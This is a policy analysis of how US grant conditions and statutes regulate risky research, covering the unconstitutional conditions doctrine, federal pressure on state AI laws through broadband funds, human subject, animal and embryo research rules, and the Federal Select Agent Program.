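A grant condition can violate the Constitution even if Congress has authorised it. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even if it had no obligation to provide the benefit. A university's freedom to refuse a grant does not by itself make every condition lawful.

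In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), a group of law schools challenged a statute that withheld federal funds from universities that did not give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers. If one part of a university refused, the whole university could lose money. The Supreme Court upheld the statute without dissent. It reasoned that the law regulated the schools' conduct, not their speech, and that Congress could have directly required them to admit recruiters. The Court held that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same requirement directly.

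*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), usually called AOSI, reached the opposite result. Congress had required groups that received money to fight HIV and AIDS to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups worried that this would alienate people they were trying to help. The court struck down the requirement, six votes to two, because it dictated what the groups themselves professed to believe. Congress may decide which activities its money supports, but it may not use that money to control a recipient's speech outside the funded program.

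A rule about experiments looks more like the one in FAIR. The government already regulates dangerous pathogens by statute, and federal courts are unlikely to find a constitutional right to make a virus more transmissible. Institution-wide review of laboratory work, including foundation-funded experiments, is therefore probably constitutional if Congress has authorised it.

Rules about publishing raise harder questions. The U.S. Government policy directs research institutions to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security or the safety of research, and this instruction is not clearly limited to funded projects. If an agency punished a university for publishing a foundation-funded paper, the university could argue that the government was using grants to control speech outside the funded program, as it had in AOSI. The government would probably reply that some of this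 information is dangerous enough to restrict directly.

### Limits on conditions for states

States have additional protection because the Constitution reserves powers to them that the federal government cannot simply take over. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The court said that such conditions must serve the general welfare, be stated clearly, relate to the purpose of the spending and not require anything unconstitutional. It added that a financial inducement could be so large that it became compulsion.

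The court first found a condition on states coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, would have taken all federal Medicaid money from states that did not expand the program. The money at risk was more than 10% of an average state's budget, while South Dakota had stood to lose less than half of 1%. The court did not say exactly where between the two a condition becomes coercive.

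Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, is a useful test of these limits. It told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their money under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to expand internet access (Federal Register, 2025). The condition would apply to "non-deployment" funds, the money left for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allowed. The order also told other agencies to consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants, as TechInformed reports.

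The condition's main weakness is that Congress did not clearly authorise it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the broadband statute does not clearly let the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), tie the money to AI policy. If a court found the text ambiguous, the analysis says, two principles would probably count against the administration. Under the major questions doctrine, agencies need clear authority from Congress before deciding matters of great economic and political importance. Courts also expect Congress to be clear when it attaches conditions to money for states.

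The connection between rural broadband and a state's rules for AI developers is also weak, which is a problem under Dole. The order tries to establish one by asking NTIA to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws could undermine the networks that the program funds. AI data centres need fast connections, but that does not explain why a state's safety rules for AI models would slow cable-laying in rural areas.

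The coercion argument is weaker. UA.News' *California accepts $1.42 billion with reservations over state laws*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, puts California's possible total at $1.86 billion, including $1.42 billion for building networks. That leaves about $440 million at risk, or less than 0.2% of a state budget of over $300 billion. This share is closer to the highway money in Dole than to Medicaid. More money would be at risk if many agencies added the same condition to their grants.

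The courts may not have to decide any of this soon. The order gave NTIA 90 days to issue a notice setting out the condition. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that about $21 billion remained in the program at the end of September, and that states were still waiting for guidance on non-deployment spending. NTIA had said the guidance would come in a later update, but it does not seem to have issued any by early December. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), published on 29 November, still listed a court ruling on the administration's efforts against state AI laws as something to watch for.

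The threat has not stopped states from trying to regulate AI. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the year before, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank cited in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, but xAI and the Justice Department had also gone to court over the original, so the broadband money may have had little to do with the change.

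Another NTIA condition in the same program goes further. It restricts states from enforcing, against companies that receive the money, certain laws on broadband prices and net neutrality (the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic equally). The restriction can cover service outside the funded areas (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*), so it works much like an institution-wide condition on a university.

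California accepted the money in November, although consumer groups had urged it to refuse. The state wrote to NTIA that unconstitutional or unauthorised conditions could not bind it, and NTIA replied that the letter was not part of the agreement. The state says it will not sign agreements with providers until the two sides resolve the dispute, and it may sue. Its choice to accept suggests that a legally doubtful condition can still have some effect, because few recipients want to turn down a billion dollars to test the law.

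### Terminated research grants

From early 2025, the Trump administration terminated thousands of research grants, many because they dealt with subjects such as diversity or gender and no longer matched its priorities. The general grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer matches agency priorities, "to the extent authorized by law", if the award's terms allow it. Researchers, universities and states sued.

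In June 2025 a federal judge in Boston, William Young, ruled that NIH had unlawfully terminated hundreds of grants and ordered it to restore them. In August the Supreme Court put the order to restore the grants on hold by five votes to four, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The majority thought claims for the money, about $783 million, probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. That court can award money for a broken agreement, but it generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant. A different five-vote majority left in place Young's ruling against the internal guidance behind the terminations.

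Universities have done better with constitutional claims. The administration froze about $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected demands that included changes to its governance and an audit of the viewpoints of its staff and students. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had retaliated against Harvard for protected speech, and the government appealed. Columbia University settled instead. It agreed to pay more than $200 million and accept an outside monitor in return for most of the roughly $400 million in grants it had lost, so no court decided whether the government could lawfully have imposed those terms.

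Researchers also won where Congress had written a specific protection into law. In February 2025 NIH tried to cap its payments for universities' overhead at 15% of the direct costs of research. A federal appeals court rejected the cap in January 2026, partly because annual spending laws had for years forbidden NIH to change how it paid those costs. NIH could not ignore that restriction just because its leaders had new priorities.

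Most safety review conditions have no such protection, so a new administration can drop or tighten them without a vote in Congress. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make existing grants easier to terminate too, including when an award no longer serves their priorities. The power to end an award quickly also lets agencies stop a dangerous experiment quickly. But a university has somewhat less to gain from following the safety rules if it may lose its grants for unrelated reasons.

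### The Risky Research Review Act

Establishing the reviewer by statute would fix some of these problems. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 854 by Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board with nine members from outside the government. They would be five life scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and a scientist serving as executive director. The president could remove them only for specified reasons such as neglect of duty, although the Trump administration has challenged similar protections at other agencies. The bill would authorise $30 million a year for the board until 2035.

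Under the bill, an agency could not fund high-risk life sciences research without the board's approval. This category covers experiments that may make certain dangerous pathogens more transmissible or virulent, and other work on them that someone could easily misuse. The board would decide by majority vote within 120 days, and could set minimum safety controls for projects it approved. In an emergency, an agency could provide temporary funding if the board had not answered within 15 days. The panel under the July 2026 policy can only make recommendations. But the bill would let the board approve research that the policy bans, if the board thought the benefits were large enough.

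Applicants would have to attest, under penalty of perjury, whether their project was high-risk and whether they were working with any select agents. The agency would have to refer any applicant who knowingly gave a false answer for debarment proceedings, whereas the July 2026 policy lets the agency decide whether to act. Applicants who answered yes would also have to disclose every source of funding for their active research. The board might then learn about an experiment funded by a foundation but could not stop it, because the board's power would cover only federal funding.

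The Senate Homeland Security Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). It went onto the Senate calendar that September, when the House version was still in committee (govinfo, 2025). The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote in August 2026, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action, and there is no sign of a vote since.

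The bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors could reintroduce it, but Peters is leaving the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Paul will also lose the chair of the committee that approved the bill.

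## Human, animal and embryo research: funding rules compared with statutes

The Risky Research Review Act would create its board by statute but would not cover privately funded laboratories. Legislators have had decades longer to decide whether to cover privately funded research on people, animals and human embryos, and they have reached different answers. Each field has some rules that apply because the work is publicly funded and some statutes that apply because of the kind of work it is. Comparing them gives an idea of what a statute adds, though the rules differ in other respects too.

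### Two sets of rules for experiments on people

The Common Rule, which American agencies jointly adopted in 1991, applies to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, supports or has otherwise chosen to regulate. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people, must approve each study and can reject it or demand changes. Participants must normally give informed consent. The rule grew out of the National Research Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the press revealed that government doctors in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Congress tied these duties to federal support. A university that wants the money gives the government a written assurance that it will comply, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of HHS, can suspend that assurance.

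A suspension can stop far more than one experiment. After a healthy 24-year-old volunteer died in a Johns Hopkins study in June 2001, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended virtually all of the institution's experiments on people until Johns Hopkins's review boards had re-evaluated them, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Human Subject Research* (2002).

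The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on consent and IRB review, under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They apply to tests of products that the FDA regulates, such as drugs, vaccines and medical devices, so they bind even companies that fund their own trials. Before giving people an unapproved vaccine, a company must normally file an application, and the FDA then has 30 days to block the trial. The agency can also inspect the trial, bar an investigator from future trials and seek prosecution. Companies have a further reason to comply, because they need FDA approval to sell the product and must submit their trial data to get it.

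A federally funded vaccine trial has to satisfy both sets of rules. A privately funded psychology experiment usually falls under neither.

### Attempts to extend the Common Rule

Until the Common Rule's last revision, an institution could close part of this gap by promising, in its assurance to the government, to follow the rule in all its research on people, whoever funded it. This promise worked like a voluntary condition on the whole institution, and it covered case (b), the privately funded project at a grant-funded university.

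The National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which President Clinton had set up, wanted a law instead. In 2001 it recommended federal legislation to guarantee independent review and informed consent in "both publicly and privately sponsored research", according to Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants*. It also wanted a single independent office to oversee the system. The commission's charter expired a few months later. Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado introduced bills to extend the federal protections both before and after the report, but Congress never passed one.

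In 2015 the agencies tried to do part of the job without Congress. They believed that they had no statutory authority to apply the Common Rule to all human research in the country, but that they could impose it on institutions as a condition of funding. Their proposed rule would have covered a clinical trial with private funding if it met three tests:

- the institution running it received federal money for other research on people that was subject to the Common Rule;
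- the FDA did not already regulate the trial;
- the institution was in the United States.

About 70 of the more than 2,100 public comments addressed this proposal, and a slim majority of those opposed it. Universities and medical centres were mostly against it, while professional associations and advocacy groups mostly supported it. The agencies set out the objections in the Federal Register (2017). Critics expected more paperwork and little extra protection, because most of the institutions concerned already sent such trials to an IRB. They said the definition of a clinical trial was broad enough to cover harmless student projects, and that an institution could move in and out of the rule as its grants began and ended. They also warned that a small institution might give up federal money altogether, which would remove the oversight it already had. Commenters added that the proposal would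 not cover facilities with no federal funding, which they considered the real gap, and that closing it was up to Congress.

The agencies considered limiting the extension to trials with more than minimal risk, but someone would then have had to sort every trial by risk. They dropped the extension in January 2017. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations, which represents companies that run trials for drug makers, welcomed the decision. Its senior vice president said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Final Rule 'modernizes' protections for clinical trial participants* (2017) that the rule should cover only federally funded trials. Industry-sponsored trials stayed under the FDA's rules.

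The agencies also decided to end the voluntary extensions, reasoning that an optional promise would not make protection consistent. This left federal officials with less authority over privately funded research than before. Universities can still require IRB review of all their human research, and almost all do, but a researcher who evades it now breaks university policy and not necessarily a federal rule.

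Under the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology, a grant for one project similarly creates duties for other projects. The policy requires much less than the 2015 proposal, only an evaluation and an annual report, which may be why it survived and the proposal did not.

### Maryland's law

Maryland had already done what the bioethics commission wanted. Its legislature passed House Bill 917 in 2002, after the Johns Hopkins death and a 2001 ruling by the state's highest court, *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute*, about a study of lead paint in young children's homes. The law requires all research using human subjects to follow the federal regulations, including research those regulations would not otherwise cover.

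The drafters of Maryland's law adopted the federal code of research ethics without its funding test, so they didn't have to write their own. The Maryland Attorney General (2002) advised the governor that the exemptions for low-risk categories remained, so some research in Maryland still needs no IRB review. The law took effect on 1 October 2002, and Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Health* shows the same two clauses in the 2026 code.

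This law formally covers all four cases, including a company with no government money, but its enforcement is weak. The legislature's analysts expected it to cost the state nothing, so it provided for no new inspectors. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but may not duplicate federal enforcement or sue if federal officials have decided that an investigation is unwarranted. Schwartz (2002), an assistant attorney general, promised OHRP that the state would forward any complaint to it and defer to it wherever it asserted jurisdiction. Anyone can ask to see an IRB's minutes and might spot a problem in them, but a company that never convened an IRB has no minutes.

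### Facebook's experiment on its users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some of the happier or sadder posts out of nearly 700,000 people's News Feeds to find out whether this affected the mood of their own posts. It did, very slightly. The users did not know they were in an experiment. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014.

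Hancock was a professor at Cornell, which had federal grants and an IRB. The IRB concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only the results. Cornell said the academics' role was limited to early discussions, analysis and writing, in a statement reproduced in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014). But the published paper lists both academics among the people who designed the research. Cornell first announced that the Army Research Office had helped pay for the study, then corrected itself and said there had been no outside funding. Army money could have brought the experiment under the Common Rule.

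Without federal money, Facebook had no federal duty to consult anyone. The journal required its authors to follow the Common Rule, which could have served as a private funding condition, but its editors published the paper anyway. They later explained in an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reprinted, that Facebook "was under no obligation to conform to the provisions of the Common Rule". The FDA's rules did not apply either, since a news feed is not a drug or a medical device. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, warned of "IRB laundering", in which a regulated institution escapes review by handing enough of the work to an unregulated one.

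Maryland was arguably the exception. MediaPost reported that James Grimmelmann and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, wrote to the state's attorney general that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid, which had misled users about how compatible they were with each other, were "in blatant violation of Maryland law". In September 2014 the attorney general, Doug Gansler, said his office would review the allegations. Facebook replied that it didn't believe the law applied to research conducted under these circumstances, according to Witte (2014) of the Associated Press. No enforcement action seems to have followed, so the argument remains untested.

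It was unclear whether Maryland's law applied to the experiment. Facebook ran it from California, and the state's lawyers had described the law as covering research conducted in Maryland, though the users must have included many Marylanders. Even if the law applied, an IRB might have waived consent, as the Common Rule allows for some studies with minimal risk. Users would then have gained a review by people outside the project, but not necessarily a chance to refuse. The state's main remedy, an injunction, could not have stopped an experiment that had ended two years earlier. Facebook set up an internal review process for its research that October, but it did so voluntarily and could change it.

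### The herpes vaccine trial on St Kitts

In the spring and summer of 2016, the company Rational Vaccines tested an experimental herpes vaccine on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Most were Americans the company had flown there, and neither the FDA nor an IRB monitored the trial, according to KFF Health News' *Offshore Human Testing Of Herpes Vaccine Stokes Debate Over U.S. Safety Rules*. The lead researcher, William Halford, was a professor at Southern Illinois University's medical school and a co-founder of the company. Private money paid for the work, and investors including Peter Thiel put $7 million into the vaccine.

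The Common Rule did not apply to the trial because no federal agency supported it. The Social Security Administration's *§ 431.101. To what does this policy apply?* shows that the Common Rule covers federally supported research abroad. If NIH had paid for the trial, the rule would have applied on St Kitts as it would have in Illinois.

The FDA's rules, by contrast, applied to privately funded trials but largely not to trials in other countries. A company may test a product abroad without the FDA's permission, but the agency will accept the results in support of an American application only if the trial met standards that include independent ethical review. Rational Vaccines therefore had a commercial reason to get such a review, but it ran its trial without one. In 2018 it told CNN that it was moving to a more "classical" approach to developing the vaccine.

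Some of Halford's work fell under the FDA's jurisdiction. KFF Health News' *FDA Launches Criminal Investigation Into Unauthorized Herpes Vaccine Research* reported in 2018 that he had injected people with the vaccine in Illinois hotel rooms in 2013, again without oversight. He also offered booster shots inside the United States, which FDA regulations prohibit, according to KFF Health News' *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial*. The FDA would not confirm that it was investigating, and no charges seem to have followed. Halford had died in June 2017. The statute plainly covered the hotel-room injections but didn't prevent them, because nobody had applied for permission and the FDA had no application to refuse.

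The St. Kitts and Nevis Ministry of Health (2017) said that its chief medical officer had convened an ethics committee to vet all medical research in the country, but Scientific American reported that nobody had approached the ministry about this trial.

The university was easier to pressure than the company. In its *Statement in Response to Rational Vaccines' Clinical Trial*, SIU School of Medicine (2018) said that it had not conducted the trial, and that Halford had not been acting for the university in a way that required him to submit it to the IRB. Someone had left the query "accurate?" in brackets after that claim. The university had nevertheless written to HHS about the trial, and a research ethics specialist told The State Journal-Register's *Investigation* that $15 million in federal research funding could be at risk if HHS found violations. The medical school also halted all its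 herpes research.

The table shows whether each rule or proposal would cover the two cases.

| Rule or proposal | Facebook's study | St Kitts trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common Rule | No, without federal funding | No, without federal funding |
| FDA rules | No, because it tested no regulated product | Mostly not, but yes for injections in the United States |
| 2015 proposal | No, because Facebook was not a federally funded research institution | No, because the trial was abroad |
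| Maryland's law | Disputed | No |
| Federal law on all research, as proposed in 2001 | Yes | Only if Congress also covered Americans' trials abroad |

The 2015 proposal would not have covered either of the cases that made the news. Those cases are weak evidence of how often such research happens. In 2001 the bioethics commission reported that an unknown amount of privately funded research was unregulated, and no federal office has counted it since.

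### Laboratory animals

Animal research allows a closer comparison, because many American universities are subject to both a funding rule and a statute. The funding rule, the Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals, covers all live vertebrates, including mice, fish and frogs, in work funded by NIH and other Public Health Service agencies. Like the Common Rule, the policy has a statutory basis, since Congress ordered standards of this kind in the Health Research Extension Act of 1985. The institution's own animal care committee reviews each project before it begins, inspects the animal rooms every six months and reports serious problems to an office at NIH. Federal officials visit only occasionally. Their main sanction is to restrict or withdraw the institution's assurance, without which NIH will not pay for animal experiments.

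The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 applies to laboratories that use covered animals if they buy or transport the animals in commerce or receive federal money. In practice this includes nearly any company with a colony of dogs, rabbits or monkeys. Roughly a thousand research facilities are registered with the Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose inspectors are supposed to visit each at least once a year, usually unannounced. Since 1985 the Act has also required each facility to have an animal care committee. USDA can fine a laboratory for each day of each violation and order it to stop.

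Since 2002 the Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal has excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research, even though mice are by far the most common mammals in laboratories. USDA had already excluded them by regulation for decades. In 2000 it settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start writing rules for them. Research organisations objected, and Congress blocked the work through a spending law and then wrote the exclusion into the Act. USDA can no longer end the exclusion without new legislation, so the permanence that attracts supporters of regulation to statutes worked against them here.

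Laboratories report using about 800,000 covered animals a year. There is no official count of the excluded rats and mice. In 2021 the veterinarian Larry Carbone estimated that American laboratories used about 111 million a year, a figure research groups called far too high. By that estimate, the Act covers less than 1% of the mammals in American laboratories. If the true number were a tenth of his, the Act would cover about 7%.

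| | Public Health Service Policy | Animal Welfare Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Federal health funding for the animal work | Use of a covered animal by a laboratory that buys or transports animals in commerce or receives federal money |
| Species | All live vertebrates | Most warm-blooded animals, but not rats, mice or birds bred for research, or farm animals in agricultural research |
| Inspections | The institution's committee, twice a year | The institution's committee, twice a year, and USDA, at least once a year |
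| Main penalties | Loss of federal money for animal work | Fines and orders to stop |
| Private company working only with mice | Not covered | Not covered |
| Private company working with rabbits | Not covered | Covered |

A company with no federal money that experiments only on mice is therefore outside both systems, while a university using NIH money for the same experiments must follow the policy. This gap comes from what Congress chose to cover, and a statute can be broader. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires licences for experiments on any living vertebrate, including mice, whoever funds them.

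Where the American statute applies, enforcement can damage a private company's business. In 2016 Santa Cruz Biotechnology, which kept goats and rabbits to produce antibodies for sale, agreed to pay $3.5 million to settle USDA's complaints about their treatment. It also gave up its registration as a research facility and its licence as an animal dealer. Such cases are rare. USDA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the department had set penalties on average 86% below the legal maximum. From 2019 the department told inspectors to carry out only partial inspections at laboratories with private accreditation.

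Neither rule gives federal inspectors much say over whether an experiment is worth doing. Both leave that judgement largely to the institution's own committee, and the Act expressly keeps USDA out of the design of research. The Act mainly adds outside inspectors and fines for a university that experiments on dogs with NIH money, but it adds the whole system of review for a private laboratory that does so without NIH money.

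### Human embryos in the United States

The US Congress has legislated on embryo research every year since 1996, but mostly on its funding. The Dickey–Wicker amendment, first attached to the 1996 spending law and renewed ever since, bars HHS from funding the creation of human embryos for research or any research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more than a low level of risk. The amendment is a statute, just as a licensing law would be, but it does not make embryo research illegal or apply to scientists who use private money.

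Many researchers have studied human embryos without federal money. In 2017 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported that it had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease. The university, foundations and a South Korean institute paid for the work. University committees reviewed it, but no federal agency had to approve it. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), a federal appeals court let NIH fund research on embryonic stem cells, even though obtaining the cells had destroyed embryos, as long as federal money had not paid for that step.

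State laws on embryo research differ widely. South Dakota makes it a crime to conduct research that destroys a human embryo. California has spent billions of dollars on stem cell research and requires an oversight committee to approve any project that uses embryonic stem cells, whoever funds it. A researcher who dislikes one state's law can move to another, as Rational Vaccines went to St Kitts.

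Another spending rule restricts the regulator instead of the researcher. Since December 2015 Congress has forbidden the FDA to use its money to consider any application for a clinical trial involving an embryo with heritable genetic changes. The rule blocks private companies as well as grantees, but only because a statute already required the FDA's permission for such a trial. The result is close to a general ban, though Congress has to renew it each year.

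### Licensing in Britain

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 makes it a crime in the United Kingdom to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, with a few exceptions. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority issues the licences, which are required regardless of who funds the work.

An applicant must show that the research needs human embryos and serves one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as understanding infertility or serious disease. An ethics committee must also approve the project. A research licence lasts at most three years, and the authority inspects licensed premises about every two years. It has usually had around two dozen research projects under licence at a time, few enough for its staff to know each one. The United States has no equivalent count because researchers there don't need a national body's permission.

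Working without a licence can bring two years in prison. No licence can allow anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (an early sign of the body's layout), whichever comes first. Breaking that limit can bring ten years in prison.

In February 2016 the authority approved an application from Kathy Niakan of the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos, on condition that an ethics committee agreed before the editing began. The Oregon team did similar work without needing a licence. The British system allowed the research, but a public body could have refused it, and the public could hear about the project before it began.

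It is harder to say how much the British statute changed what scientists did. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York reported growing human embryos for up to 13 days, longer than anyone had before, and both stopped before day 14. The Cambridge researchers would have risked prison by continuing, while the Rockefeller researchers were subject only to professional guidelines, which they followed. But both were prominent laboratories with reputations to protect, and a less visible one might have behaved differently. The countries also differ in more than legal form. The British Parliament acted on the advice of a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, and one authority regulates both embryo research and fertility clinics. In the United States the argument about embryos has been tied to the one about abortion, and no Congress has come close to licensing the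 research.

The 14-day limits have since diverged. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many American laboratories follow, dropped its flat ban on growing embryos beyond 14 days so that committees could consider proposals case by case. The British authority proposed in 2024 to extend its limit to 28 days, but it can't make the change itself, because Parliament wrote the number into the Act.

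A statute can also fall behind the science it covers. The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation, and in 2001 a High Court judge ruled that it did not cover embryos made by cloning, because cloning does not involve fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. The higher courts then reversed the ruling, and in 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along. Scientists can now grow structures from stem cells that closely resemble early embryos, and the Act does not clearly apply to those either. In July 2024 a group of British researchers and ethicists published a voluntary code of practice for this work.

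## Licensing dangerous materials: pathogens and nuclear research

A scientist in Britain can't begin research on a human embryo outside the body until a public body has agreed to it. Many statutes give officials less power than that. The powers differ mainly in what has to happen before work starts:

- Under a notification rule, people must tell an authority what they are about to do, but they don't need its agreement.
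- Under a registration rule, they must put themselves on an official list, and the authority normally has to accept anyone who supplies the right information.
- Under a licensing rule, they must wait for permission, which the authority can refuse, limit or withdraw.
- A stop power requires nothing beforehand, but lets the authority halt work that is already under way.

The United States uses notification, registration, licensing and orders to stop work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a laboratory that sends out a dangerous pathogen to test how well others can identify it must tell federal officials at least seven days before sending it. A food factory must register with the FDA but does not need its approval first. A nuclear reactor needs a licence. If federal inspectors consider an area of a mine immediately dangerous, they can order miners out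 of it.

A power to stop research is of little use if officials do not know about the work, so legislators often combine it with a notification requirement. Under the FDA's rules for drug trials, for example, a trial can go ahead if officials do not object within 30 days, whereas an applicant for a licence has to wait for approval.

Laboratories "register" with the Federal Select Agent Program, but in practice the registration is a licence, because officials can refuse it or later revoke it.

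### How the Federal Select Agent Program works

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist connections, bought plague bacteria by mail. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them. Funding conditions could not have stopped him because he had no grant. In 1996 Congress ordered controls on transfers of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people, it extended the controls to possession and use.

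The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, runs the program with USDA. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, HHS must list the agents that could pose a severe threat to public health. It must consider how contagious each agent is, how it affects people, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. It must also review the list every two years. In August 2026 the HHS rules listed 44 agents or groups of agents, including Ebola virus, ricin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. USDA has its own lists for diseases of animals and plants. The lists also cover genetically modified versions of the agents on them.

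Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must apply for a certificate. The application describes the building, the agents, the planned work and the people who will have access. Officials inspect the site and issue the certificate only if the laboratory meets the rules. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location and specific agents and activities, so a laboratory needs approval before changing any of them. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 126 approvals of new work objectives and 551 of changes to existing ones.

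Each person with access to an agent must also pass a security check, in which the FBI searches criminal, immigration and other databases. Anyone who owns at least half of a private company with a certificate also needs approval. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had permission to handle listed agents. The program turned away 18 that year, including seven who were in the country unlawfully and six with serious criminal convictions. Four people appealed, without success.

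Inspectors can arrive without warning and copy any records about the regulated work. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, when 230 institutions and companies were registered with the program.

Three kinds of experiment need separate approval:

- giving a listed agent resistance to a drug, if it isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and this could make the disease harder to control;
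- engineering DNA that contains the genes for an extremely lethal listed toxin, which in practice means botulinum toxin;
- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with parts of the 2003 SARS virus that help it cause disease, or the reverse.

In 2024 laboratories made only two such requests, both involving botulinum toxin, and officials approved both. The categories do not include making a listed virus more transmissible. A laboratory would still need that work listed on its certificate, and officials can refuse or withdraw a certificate if they consider it necessary to protect public health. But the rules do not require officials to weigh an experiment's benefits against its risks, which reviewers did under P3CO.

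### Penalties

Losing a grant does not by itself stop a laboratory's work, but if officials suspend or revoke its certificate, the laboratory must immediately stop using the agents and secure them. A refusal or revocation stays in force during an appeal.

Violations can also lead to civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. The U.S. Code's *18 USC 175b* makes it a crime to knowingly possess a listed agent without the required registration, or to transfer one to someone the sender has reason to believe is unregistered. These crimes can bring up to five years in prison, according to the Division of Select Agents and Toxins' *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*, an archived CDC page.

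The penalties apply to private organisations as well as grantees. The HHS inspector general's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* records that in 2005 a Pennsylvania corporation agreed to pay $15,000 over an allegation that it possessed an agent without registering, and a Maryland institute agreed to pay $150,000 over an alleged transfer to an unregistered recipient. In the best-known case, the CDC suspended Texas A&M's work with listed agents in 2007 after the university failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis in the laboratory. The university later paid $1 million.

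Most years are quieter. In 2024 officials did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they referred one entity for a possible fine. They told the FBI about nine losses of regulated agents, most of which turned out to be record-keeping errors. Laboratories reported 273 releases, which include possible exposures of workers, and none caused illness. These figures may mean that the rules work well or that inspectors are lenient, but they aren't enough to tell which.

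### Private laboratories and unlisted agents

At the end of 2024, about 39 of the program's registered entities (17%) were companies and about 12 (5%) were private non-profit organisations. The program therefore covers case (d), companies with no government money.

But the program covers only listed agents. The July 2026 policy on dangerous gain-of-function research covers any biological agent but binds only those who receive federal money.

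| | Institution with federal life sciences funding | Private laboratory with no federal money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making a listed agent more dangerous | Select agent rules and July 2026 policy | Select agent rules |
| Making an unlisted agent more dangerous | July 2026 policy | Neither |

The Boston University coronavirus would fall in the bottom row, because the virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list. If a company without federal money repeated the experiment, it would not need approval from the Federal Select Agent Program or have to report the work under the July 2026 policy.

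A private laboratory can also go unnoticed. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, saw a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. The building held an unlicensed laboratory run by a private company, with hundreds of mice and many containers labelled as infectious agents. The CDC reported finding no select agents there. If that was right, the company had no duty to register with the program, however poorly it ran the laboratory.

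HHS could probably narrow the gap without a new law. It added the combinations of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses to the list in 2021, even though the ordinary COVID-19 virus was not on it. It could add other kinds of modified virus in the same way, but would have to foresee each kind and show that it met the statute's test.

Congress could base licensing on outcomes instead of a list. A scientist would then risk prison over a question that experts might reasonably dispute, such as whether a virus is more harmful than its parent. Courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A list is much clearer, which is one reason to keep it despite its inevitable gaps. Congress could combine the two by requiring anyone who might be doing such work to ask for a ruling first, and punishing only those who failed to ask or ignored the ruling.

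### Licences for nuclear research

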